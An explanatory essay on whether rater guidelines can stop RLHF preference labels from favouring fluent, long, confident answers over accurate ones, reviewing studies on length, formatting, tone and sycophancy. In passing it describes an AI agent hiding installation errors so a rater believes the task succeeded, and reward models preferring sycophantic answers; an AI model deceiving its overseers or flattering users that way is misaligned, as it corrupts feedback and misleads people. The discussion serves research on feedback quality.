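# Can annotation guidelines correct preference data that rewards eloquence over objectivity?

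## What does it mean for preference labels to reward eloquence over objectivity?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose. Companies that build chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these labels in large numbers and use them to train the models towards the kind of answer people choose. The person choosing is called a rater (or "annotator" or "labeler" in some papers). Raters on paid projects usually work from a written guideline on what to judge and how to weigh it.

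People can prefer an answer because it reads well. When one answer is correct but plain and the other is wrong but fluent, neatly formatted and confident in tone, some raters will choose the wrong one, and their labels will then favour it. Better guidelines and training seem the natural remedy, because they influence the choice before anyone trains a model on it. Whether they can work depends largely on why raters chose the wrong answer.

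### From a choice to a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to train language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps: training a language model to follow users' requests, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

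The standard example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in the training set yielded about ten times as many pairwise labels.

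A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, a score, instead of text. During training it receives the prompt with the chosen answer and the prompt with the rejected answer, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. After training, the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other.

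In the last step, the chat model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the chat model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. No rater labels the answers at this stage, so a fault in the reward model's scores directly affects the training.

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. If one rater liked an answer's headings and another checked its dates, their labels would be the same. Interfaces often ask for more than a simple choice. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced this to a binary signal for the reward model, as Lambert notes in the book's chapter on preference data. He also points out that the chosen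 answer need not be correct. It only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits domains where someone can check the result. For a maths problem with a known solution, a developer can mark the correct answer as "chosen" without asking a rater. Human labels therefore probably matter most for advice, explanation, summaries and open questions, which have no answer key, so a rater has to judge accuracy by reading.

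### Polish, length and objectivity

Polish is an answer's fluency, formatting and assertiveness, as distinct from what it claims. Assertiveness is the degree to which a text presents its claims as settled fact. Developers can deliberately increase or decrease it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did so with a hidden instruction telling the model to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. The instruction affected content as well as tone, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

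Objectivity here means factual accuracy, faithfulness to any source the user supplied, and confidence that matches the evidence. Hosking and colleagues separate the first two. An answer fails on factuality if it is wrong about the world, whatever the request said. It fails on faithfulness, which they label "inconsistency", if it misrepresents or changes information in the request. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is factually wrong but can still be faithful to the article.

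An answer whose confidence matches the evidence should be firm when the evidence is clear. In the guideline that Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters, the example question is why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Calling the matter unclear is a bad answer, because the premise is false and the answer should refute it.

Length can usually be grouped with polish, but it is the least clear-cut case because a longer answer may hold more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer, as a judge sees it, into "desirability", which covers correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which grows with length. Answers repeated three times were longer but held no more information, and they won less often than the originals. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise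 ones. These tests used GPT-4 as an AI judge (a language model that researchers prompt to compare answers in place of a human rater), so the results only suggest how people might judge.

A more informative answer isn't necessarily correct either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of answers about images. The judges were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than chance when the researchers raised that share to half. A judge that relies on informativeness can seem competent when informative answers are mostly right.

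A guideline that told raters to pick the shorter answer would discard good labels along with bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues used a more modest guideline, under which it is helpful to avoid "overly long or rambling answers" and repetition of the question.

### A formula with two weights

The reward-model loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a standard way to turn wins and losses in pairwise contests into ratings. It gives each answer a hidden score and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at σ(score of A − score of B). To separate eloquence from objectivity, split that difference into two parts:

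P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(accuracy weight × accuracy gap + style weight × polish gap)

The accuracy gap is how much more accurate A seems to the rater than B, and the polish gap is how much more polished A is than B. Each weight is how much one unit of its gap moves the choice.

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. Answer A gives the right year in one flat sentence, while answer B gives the wrong year in three smooth paragraphs, and the rater knows that B's year is wrong. For illustration, let the accuracy gap be +1 and the polish gap −1, with weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 1.0 for style. The sum is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and σ(−0.4) is about 0.40, so the rater chooses the correct answer about 40% of the time. Halving the style weight raises the sum to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the share to about 52%. Doubling the accuracy weight instead raises the sum to 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 and the share to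 about 55%. Making both changes raises the share to about 67%.

The move from 40% to 52% matters more than its size suggests because it changes which answer earns the higher reward. A reward model that fitted a large set of such choices perfectly would score the wrong answer 0.4 higher than the right one before the change and 0.1 lower after it. Reinforcement learning pushes the chat model towards whichever answer has the higher score, so it would now push towards the right one. That push would be weak, though, and nearly half the labels on pairs like this one would still favour the wrong year.

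Wu and Aji built such pairs deliberately for *Style Over Substance*, in which crowd workers, experts and language models compared intentionally flawed answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) fit a version of the formula to real votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It started from a case much like the bridge example, with one model that is strong on substance but terse and another that is weaker on correctness but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. LMSYS ran the usual Bradley-Terry regression, with one coefficient for each model, and added coefficients for answer length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each style feature enters the regression as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, because 20 extra tokens (word fragments) matter much more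 in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. Length was the dominant style factor.

This "style control" is meant to answer the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method for its own ratings, reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

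Style control adjusts the ranking computed from the votes, whereas a guideline tries to change the votes themselves. The regression also doesn't include a measure of accuracy. Each model's coefficient includes everything the style features don't explain, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French arena, warns against reading it as pure skill. LMSYS itself notes that length and quality can rise together for a good reason, as when a model writes out its reasoning on a hard problem. To estimate a weight for accuracy, someone has to check the answers for errors separately from the vote.

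The formula also simplifies by trading off polish against accuracy smoothly, whereas a rater who rejects any answer containing a false statement does not. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation of human preference, which seems about right.

### What would count as a correction

On a pair like the bridge example, a label is corrected when a rater with guidance chooses the more accurate answer but would have chosen the more polished one without it. A guideline could do this by lowering the style weight, or by raising the accuracy weight so that a known error counts more against an answer. It could also reduce missed errors, the false statements that a rater does not notice and so cannot penalise. Finding more errors changes the accuracy gap in the formula, not the weights. If the rater overlooks the wrong year, that gap is zero, however much they care about accuracy.

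If two answers are equally accurate, a preference for the better-written one does not need correcting unless the developer has decided that style should not count at all. Whether style should count depends on what users want.

### Valuing style and being misled by it

Two raters can choose B for different reasons and leave the same label. One notices that B has the wrong year but chooses it anyway because they value its full and pleasant explanation. Another wants the accurate answer and mistakes B for it because B sounds like it was written by someone who knows the subject.

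Raters who value style are not obviously making a mistake. Lambert defends this preference with the example of a user who panics about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm one can give much the same advice, and the warm one may serve the user better. A guideline can tell these raters how much weight to give style relative to an error.

Eloquence can mislead raters about whether an answer is accurate. Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts, and that fluency is easier to judge than factuality. When the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves, they found that crowd workers had underestimated factual errors and unfaithfulness, especially in assertive answers. These workers were asked to mark errors, not to say which answer they liked, so a taste for confident prose is a poor explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks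 are a good estimate of the truth but not a guarantee of it.

Length can mislead in the same way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised that estimate even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the effects of the answer and its explanation separately. Participants got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after they saw an AI's predicted answer. Adding the AI's explanation left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their mean confidence from 3.61 to 3.81. That rise was small, and neither experiment collected preference labels, but both show the mechanism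 at issue, in which confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the distinction. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that the rater compares the true values of two outcomes. The paper instead models a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the values they expect given that belief. In one example, an AI agent installs software and hides the error messages. The rater wants a working installation, but sees a clean log, believes the installation worked, and prefers the run in which the agent hid the failure. An instruction about values would not help, because the rater's values are not at fault.

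The bridge example can show how much the remedies' effects differ. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the correct, plain answer, again with illustrative numbers. The first two raters give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and style a weight of 1.0. The third gives accuracy a weight of 1.0 and style no weight of its own, but treats polish as evidence of accuracy, so B seems more accurate by 0.4.

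| Rater | At the start | Style weight halved | Accuracy weight doubled | Once the rater sees the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the error, values style | 40% | 52% | 55% | 40% |
| Overlooks the error, values style | 27% | 38% | 27% | 40% |
| Misled by polish | 40% | 40% | 31% | 73% |

The first and third raters start by making the same choices. An instruction to care more about accuracy helps the first but makes the third's choices worse, because the third acts more firmly on a false belief. Finding the error doesn't help the first, who already knew about it, but nearly doubles the third's success.

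This also complicates measurement. If a researcher varies only the polish of answers that are equally accurate, both raters will tend to prefer the polished one. The measured style weight then combines how much raters value polish with their mistaken beliefs about accuracy. Only a separate question about accuracy, or a record of the errors raters marked, can separate the two.

### The parts of a guideline programme

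Developers set the relative weight of qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness in their written guidelines, whether or not they think of it that way. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labeling training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. Under the evaluation guideline, a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low, but in most cases the more truthful and harmless answer should rank higher.

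Worked examples, like the one about Clinton and jail, show raters how to apply the instructions to a case. An entry test determines who gets to label. OpenAI's candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with the researchers on the flagging and ranking. The test did not separately measure whether candidates could spot false statements. Feedback came through onboarding, a shared chat room for questions, and revisions to the instructions during the project.

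The remaining part is the audit, a check on labels after raters submit them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in its series, combined manual reviews with automated checks. HelpSteer also used fuller guidelines, a training course and preliminary assignments that raters had to pass before joining. Hosking and colleagues expected that precise instructions, multiple examples and knowledgeable, trained raters would only partly reduce the influence of first impressions, but they did not test this.

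The result of an audit depends heavily on what it compares the labels with. A common measure is agreement between raters. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had taken no screening test. But raters who all believe the same confident falsehood will agree perfectly, and only a check against the facts would catch the error.

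## How strongly do raters favour length, formatting and confidence?

Most estimates of rater bias come from labels collected for another purpose. Researchers compare the chosen and rejected answers in each pair and look for features that predict the choice. They often use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset from 2022, in which crowd workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. They also often use votes from Chatbot Arena (LMArena in some papers), where visitors vote without any guideline. The instruction to pick the more helpful answer gave HH-RLHF workers little guidance on how to weigh style against accuracy.

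### Length

Length was the largest style effect in LMSYS's analysis of Arena votes, but most chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF differ very little in length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured the dataset's pairs, of which there are about 169,000. Chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. The medians were 739 and 716.

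That is a gap of less than 2%, though the percentage may be too low. The paper's sample entries contain the whole conversation, which is the same in both texts up to the last reply. If the counts include this shared text, the replies are much shorter than 940 characters, and the 16-character difference, which the shared text doesn't affect, is a larger fraction of their length.

An average difference is also a poor guide to how much raters care about length. Suppose that every pair differed by exactly d characters and that raters chose the longer answer with probability p. The average difference between chosen and rejected answers would then be:

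p × d − (1 − p) × d = d × (2p − 1)

Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of 16. If the two answers in every pair differed by 160 characters, that average would mean that raters chose the longer one 55% of the time. If they differed by only 20, it would mean 90%. Real differences vary from pair to pair, so the average could reflect a weak preference for length, or a fairly strong one among pairs that were usually close in length. When Oprea and Bâra gave length to a reward model as a separate input, the model's accuracy at picking out the chosen answer rose from 72% to 75%. Still, a developer who trained a reward model on HH-RLHF would not be using examples in which the chosen answer was reliably much longer.

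Raters also disagree with each other about length. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets with each rater's individual judgement. Four raters compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Leaving aside pairs where nobody felt strongly, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and coded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the answers. These causes are the researchers' readings, not reasons the raters gave, and a factual error that the researchers overlooked would make style seem more important than it was.

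An average can hide opposite preferences among raters. If half the raters gave length a style weight of +1 and the other half −1, the first group would choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time and the second group 27%. The pooled labels would split evenly between longer and shorter answers, even though length influenced every rater. If these raters followed a guideline to ignore length, many of their individual choices would change, but longer answers would still win half the time overall.

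### Formatting

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent estimate for formatting. It analysed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. It turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learned to describe each difference with a few recurring features, on average four out of a possible 32. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in word count held constant.

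In the Arena votes, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. If the effect is symmetric, the more heavily formatted answer in a pair wins about 60% of the time. Such formatting appeared in 45% of the pairs, so it could influence a large share of the labels. Refusing the request lowered the win rate by 31 points but appeared in only 16% of the pairs.

The 19 points are hard to interpret because the two answers in an Arena pair usually come from different models. A model that formats heavily may also give better advice, and some of that advantage would appear in the regression as an effect of formatting. Movva and colleagues say explicitly that their effects are correlations. They also filtered out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.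 Their estimate is therefore little evidence of whether voters would accept a known error for the sake of neat headings.

Raters also disagree about formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that it contributed to 20% of the disagreements they coded in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Preferred style varies between groups. Reddit users in Movva and colleagues' data preferred jokes and informal language, which raters in HH-RLHF disliked.

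### Confident tone

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters didn't reward phrases like "I'm certain", contrary to the researchers' expectations. They searched for expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the four datasets behind an open-source reward model: HH-RLHF, two OpenAI collections and one synthetic set. Because one set is synthetic, the totals don't describe human choices alone.

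Expressions of certainty were less common in chosen texts than in rejected ones (2.72% against 2.95%), as were hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps" (4.47% against 5.02%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 8% less often than texts with expressions of certainty and 9% less often than plain statements. Plain statements also beat texts with expressions of certainty. The raters seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked expressions of certainty.

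Readers treat a plain statement as a confident one, which makes the distinction less important. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people a hard trivia question about a country's capital, with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants could rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A guideline that only warned raters about phrases like "I'm certain" would therefore miss most of the problem, because an answer can sound confident without them.

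A rater who cares only about accuracy might also avoid hedged answers, since models tend to hedge when they are more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%. Answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. If the same pattern held in the preference datasets, which contain different answers, choosing the unhedged answer would often be sensible.

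One of their tests separated wording from accuracy by giving the reward model questions about capitals, paired with openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Differences in accuracy can't explain these scores, because the test varied the openings rather than the facts. The reward model had learned to penalise the wording itself, whatever the raters' original reasons for their choices.

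Newer evidence suggests that the penalty for expressing uncertainty depends on the setting. Movva and colleagues found that answers in HH-RLHF lost 14 points if they expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly. That feature combines honest doubt with evasion, and a good guideline would treat the two differently. Definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit. But in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, answers that asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral lost 8 points. Raters may well want confidence about facts and restraint about politics. If so, a single style weight for confidence would be misleading.

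### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of whether raters encourage it. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more assertive and closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these comparisons correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, almost matching the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model for the same data.

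Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of about 0.24 in the two-weight formula, well below the 1.0 in the bridge example. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning. The main weakness is that GPT-4 judged truthfulness, so the regression could not properly control for accuracy where GPT-4 missed an error.

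Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions. One answer persuasively endorsed the misconception, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so when they chose the wrong answer, they probably found its argument convincing rather than flattering.

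The reward model for Claude 2, trained on human and AI judgements, was less likely to prefer a truthful answer when it was brief. It preferred a sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by choosing each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

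A preference for agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI judge to rate whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

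| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. This counts against the simple explanation that raters like flattery. Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when they should have welcomed disagreement, which is more worrying.

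Ties were common, especially in Community Alignment, where the two answers were equally agreeable in 69.8% of pairs. This could explain some of its small gap, but probably not all of it, because with ties excluded, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and in only 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters judged differently because of how each project framed the task, with Arena voters picking a personal favourite and Community Alignment raters perhaps thinking more about values. That would be encouraging for guidelines, but the projects also differed in their prompts, raters and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instructions. The gaps also aren't adjusted for length or for the answers' overall quality.

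Preference labels may not be the main source of sycophancy, so even perfect labels might leave a good deal of it in place. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and other developers' preference data may have stronger effects. But the result fits with Sharma and colleagues' observation that sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began.

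### Why natural data and controlled pairs can disagree

The estimates above are mostly correlations in natural data, meaning answer pairs that weren't designed to test a particular feature. Counterfactual pairs test raters' taste more directly, because the two answers differ in one feature and as little as possible otherwise. The two methods can give very different results for the same raters.

One reason is that natural pairs may hardly vary in the feature. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, so the style stayed fairly consistent while the content varied.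 Even a strong preference for headings would be hard to detect in Community Alignment. Counterfactual pairs supply the missing contrast, but the difference is often larger than raters normally see. A strong preference between a 100-word answer and a 400-word answer is weak evidence of how raters would choose between answers that differ by three words.

Natural data also mixes the feature's effect with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose raters ignore formatting and always choose the more accurate answer, and the formatted answer is more accurate in 70% of pairs. Formatted answers will win 70% of the time in the natural data but only 50% in counterfactual pairs, where accuracy is equal. The mixture can also hide a real bias. Raters might like long answers to ordinary questions, but prefer a short refusal to a long, compliant answer when the request is dangerous. HH-RLHF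 contains both kinds of conversation, so its average length gap could understate the preference for long answers to ordinary questions.

Counterfactual pairs have a problem too, because rewriting an answer rarely changes only one thing. Hosking and colleagues' cautious answers, for example, were also shorter. Removing the hedge from a true statement, such as "it may have opened in 1932", can make it false, and an answer can be shortened without losing information only if it was padded.

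The natural correlation is often the more relevant of the two for predicting what a reward model will learn. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice. In the 70% example, the raters have no style bias for a guideline to correct, but a reward model trained on their labels could still learn to score formatting highly. To prevent that, the developer would have to change which pairs the raters see, for instance by adding more pairs in which the plain answer is the accurate one.

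## Do written instructions change which answer raters choose?

Written instructions probably change some of raters' choices, but nobody seems to have measured how many. A direct test would randomly assign raters different guidelines and have them compare the same chat answers. No published study appears to have done this for length or polish, though a company may have done it privately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question people answered, but their participants compared short runs of a simple game. The rest of the evidence comes from studies with other aims.

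### Four forms of instruction

Guidelines can deal with style in four main ways, and one guideline can combine all four. A ban is an instruction to disregard a feature, such as "ignore length". A priority order sets which quality matters more when two conflict. A checklist requires raters to record specific errors before they judge the whole answer. A required fact-check means they must look up the answer's claims.

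The study here with the most detailed list of what to ignore asked raters to reward eloquence and disregard accuracy. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which of three models wrote the most natural Norwegian. They hired five students, all native speakers, and told them to ignore accuracy, completeness, creativity and length, and to consider formatting only if it affected readability or sentence structure. The guideline also listed fluency errors to look for, from wrong word order to phrases translated too literally from English. Each student practised on ten examples, discussed disagreements in a seminar, and then compared 300 pairs.

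The study had no group without the ban, so it can't show what difference the ban made. There is indirect evidence, though, that the students followed it. Samuel and colleagues trained a separate model to score fluency, using learners' sentences paired with corrected versions, and Norwegian sentences paired with versions translated into English and back. The two texts in each pair mean much the same thing, so the model could learn little from them about accuracy or completeness. Yet it chose the same winner as the students in 85.5% of the answer pairs where the students agreed on one. The students therefore seem to have judged mostly by fluency, unless the more fluent answers were also better in other ways.

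Even if raters perfectly obeyed this instruction to ignore accuracy, that would be weak evidence that they could obey one to ignore polish. Raters can ignore accuracy by not checking it, but they notice polish from the first line and would have to discount an impression they have already formed. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) has the same limitation. Its six raters compared answers to coding prompts on behalf of a described user, and the researchers told them that correctness was not the criterion.

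The best-documented example of a priority order is still InstructGPT, where helpfulness came first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues were exploring how to make the model put truthfulness and harmlessness first some of the time, mainly through refusals, and they worried that it would start refusing innocuous requests. That reason for caution about the stricter order in training has little to do with polish, but the helpfulness-first order applied to all the training comparisons. The evaluation guideline gives "writing in clear language" as its first example of helpful behaviour. If the training version defined helpfulness the same way, raters were told to put one part of polish above truth.

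Raters compared different answers under the two orders, so their labels can't show what the reversal changed. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do, but that is weak evidence that they followed the instructions.

Mercor, a company that recruits people to label data for AI developers, also puts helpfulness first. In its *Example RLHF guidelines*, raters rank answers on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". Moving accuracy to the top would not necessarily remove a preference for length, because Mercor defines an accurate answer partly as one that includes all the relevant information. Many developers don't publish an order. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found none in OpenAI's account of GPT-4 or in its follow-up work.

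Each form of instruction targets a different quantity in the two-weight formula, and each is unlikely to help a certain type of rater.

| Form | What it should change | Who it is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on style | Lowers the style weight | Raters who take polish as evidence of accuracy |
| Accuracy-first order | Raises the accuracy weight | Raters who overlook the error |
| Checklist | Raises the accuracy weight and may reduce missed errors | Raters who fill it in from a first impression |
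| Required fact-check | Reduces missed errors | Raters who know about the error and prefer the polished answer anyway |

### What a checklist did to quality scores

Hosking and colleagues came closest to comparing two guidelines. They collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were human-written reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowd workers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group first marked which of ten types of error each answer contained, such as repetition, refusal or a false statement, and then scored it too. The researchers combined four people's ratings of each answer.

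In the group that scored freely, a regression of the scores on the error marks gave refusals the largest weight and gave factual errors and unfaithfulness much smaller ones. The checklist group's scores correlated more closely with almost every type of error. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, in which people who have just looked for particular errors let them influence the overall score more. If they are right, a checklist makes accuracy count for more in the overall score, as a developer would want.

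The comparison is flawed, though, because only the checklist group marked errors. Its correlation compares people's marks with their own scores, while the other correlation compares those marks with different people's scores. If four people happen to dislike an answer, they will probably score it low and may also be quicker to mark it as wrong. Four other people might like the same answer and score it high, which would weaken the correlation between the first group's marks and the second group's scores. The checklist group's correlation could therefore be stronger even if the checklist didn't change anyone's judgement.

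This could produce a sizeable difference. Suppose that a group's average impression of an answer has two parts, one that any group would share, with a variance of 1, and one peculiar to the four people who happened to rate it, with a variance of 0.5. Let the score equal the impression, and let the error marks depend partly on it, so that marks and scores from the same group correlate at −0.50. The correlation between those marks and another group's scores is then:

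−0.50 × 1 / (1 + 0.5) = −0.33

The correlation would be 50% stronger in the checklist group even if the checklist had no effect. A fairer test would compare both groups' scores with error marks from a third set of people. The researchers' own error marks from their later experiment could be used for this, since they also collected both kinds of score in that experiment and have released their data.

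Average scores avoid the problem, because both groups rated the same answers and the comparison doesn't depend on who marked the errors.

| Who wrote the answers | Scored freely | Scored after the checklist | Change | Answers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 | −0.13 | 4.17% |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 | +0.01 | 5.56% |
| People (reference texts) | 3.62 | 3.50 | −0.12 | 8.33% |
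| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 | −0.08 | 5.00% |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 | +0.03 | 6.94% |

The average scores don't support the idea that the checklist made raters penalize factual errors more, though five averages can't rule it out. If it had, scores should have fallen more for rows with higher factual-error rates, giving a clearly negative correlation between error rate and change in score. The correlation across the five rows is about +0.13. The human-written references had the highest rate of marked factual errors and fell from third place to last, which fits such an effect, but they fell only 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and the bottom three averages in the checklist group lie within 0.02 of each other. Falcon fell slightly further with the fewest marked factual errors, and Command 6B rose with the second most.

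The later experiment, which replaced the references with answers from Llama 2, is no more encouraging. The two groups ranked the five models in the same order, apart from a tie in the free scores. This time the checklist group scored every model slightly higher, by 0.02 to 0.11 points. Llama 2 had the most marked errors in total, but its score rose by 0.11, as much as the score for MPT, which had less than half as many errors. Shifts of about 0.1 may just be ordinary differences between two groups of crowd workers.

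There are other reasons for caution. The paper doesn't report random assignment to the two groups. The checklist task also paid £0.60 per pair instead of £0.30, presumably because it took longer, so even a real effect might come from slower reading rather than the checklist itself. And raters scored each answer instead of choosing between two.

The checklist group also had no instruction to count errors heavily. Like the other group, they scored each answer by imagining how happy they would be with it as a user. A checklist combined with an accuracy-first rule might well do more, so the study is a weak test of what a careful guideline could achieve.

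One part of the study tests whether raters followed a written instruction. The checklist told them to judge factuality regardless of what the request had said, and to keep the different errors separate where possible. The researchers then included some answers written for other prompts, which were irrelevant to the request on screen but no more likely to be false. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong and self-contradictory. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the marks despite the instruction. If a good impression works in the same way, raters using a checklist would still reward polish by marking polished answers as more accurate.

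### Asking raters to look things up

The same checklist told raters to use Wikipedia or Google to check any facts in the answer. This was the closest the study came to requiring a fact-check, although raters didn't have to report what they had looked up. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that the crowd and the researchers marked as wrong in the later experiment, where a hidden instruction set the tone of the answers.

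| Tone of the answers | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Unfaithful to the request: crowd | Unfaithful to the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

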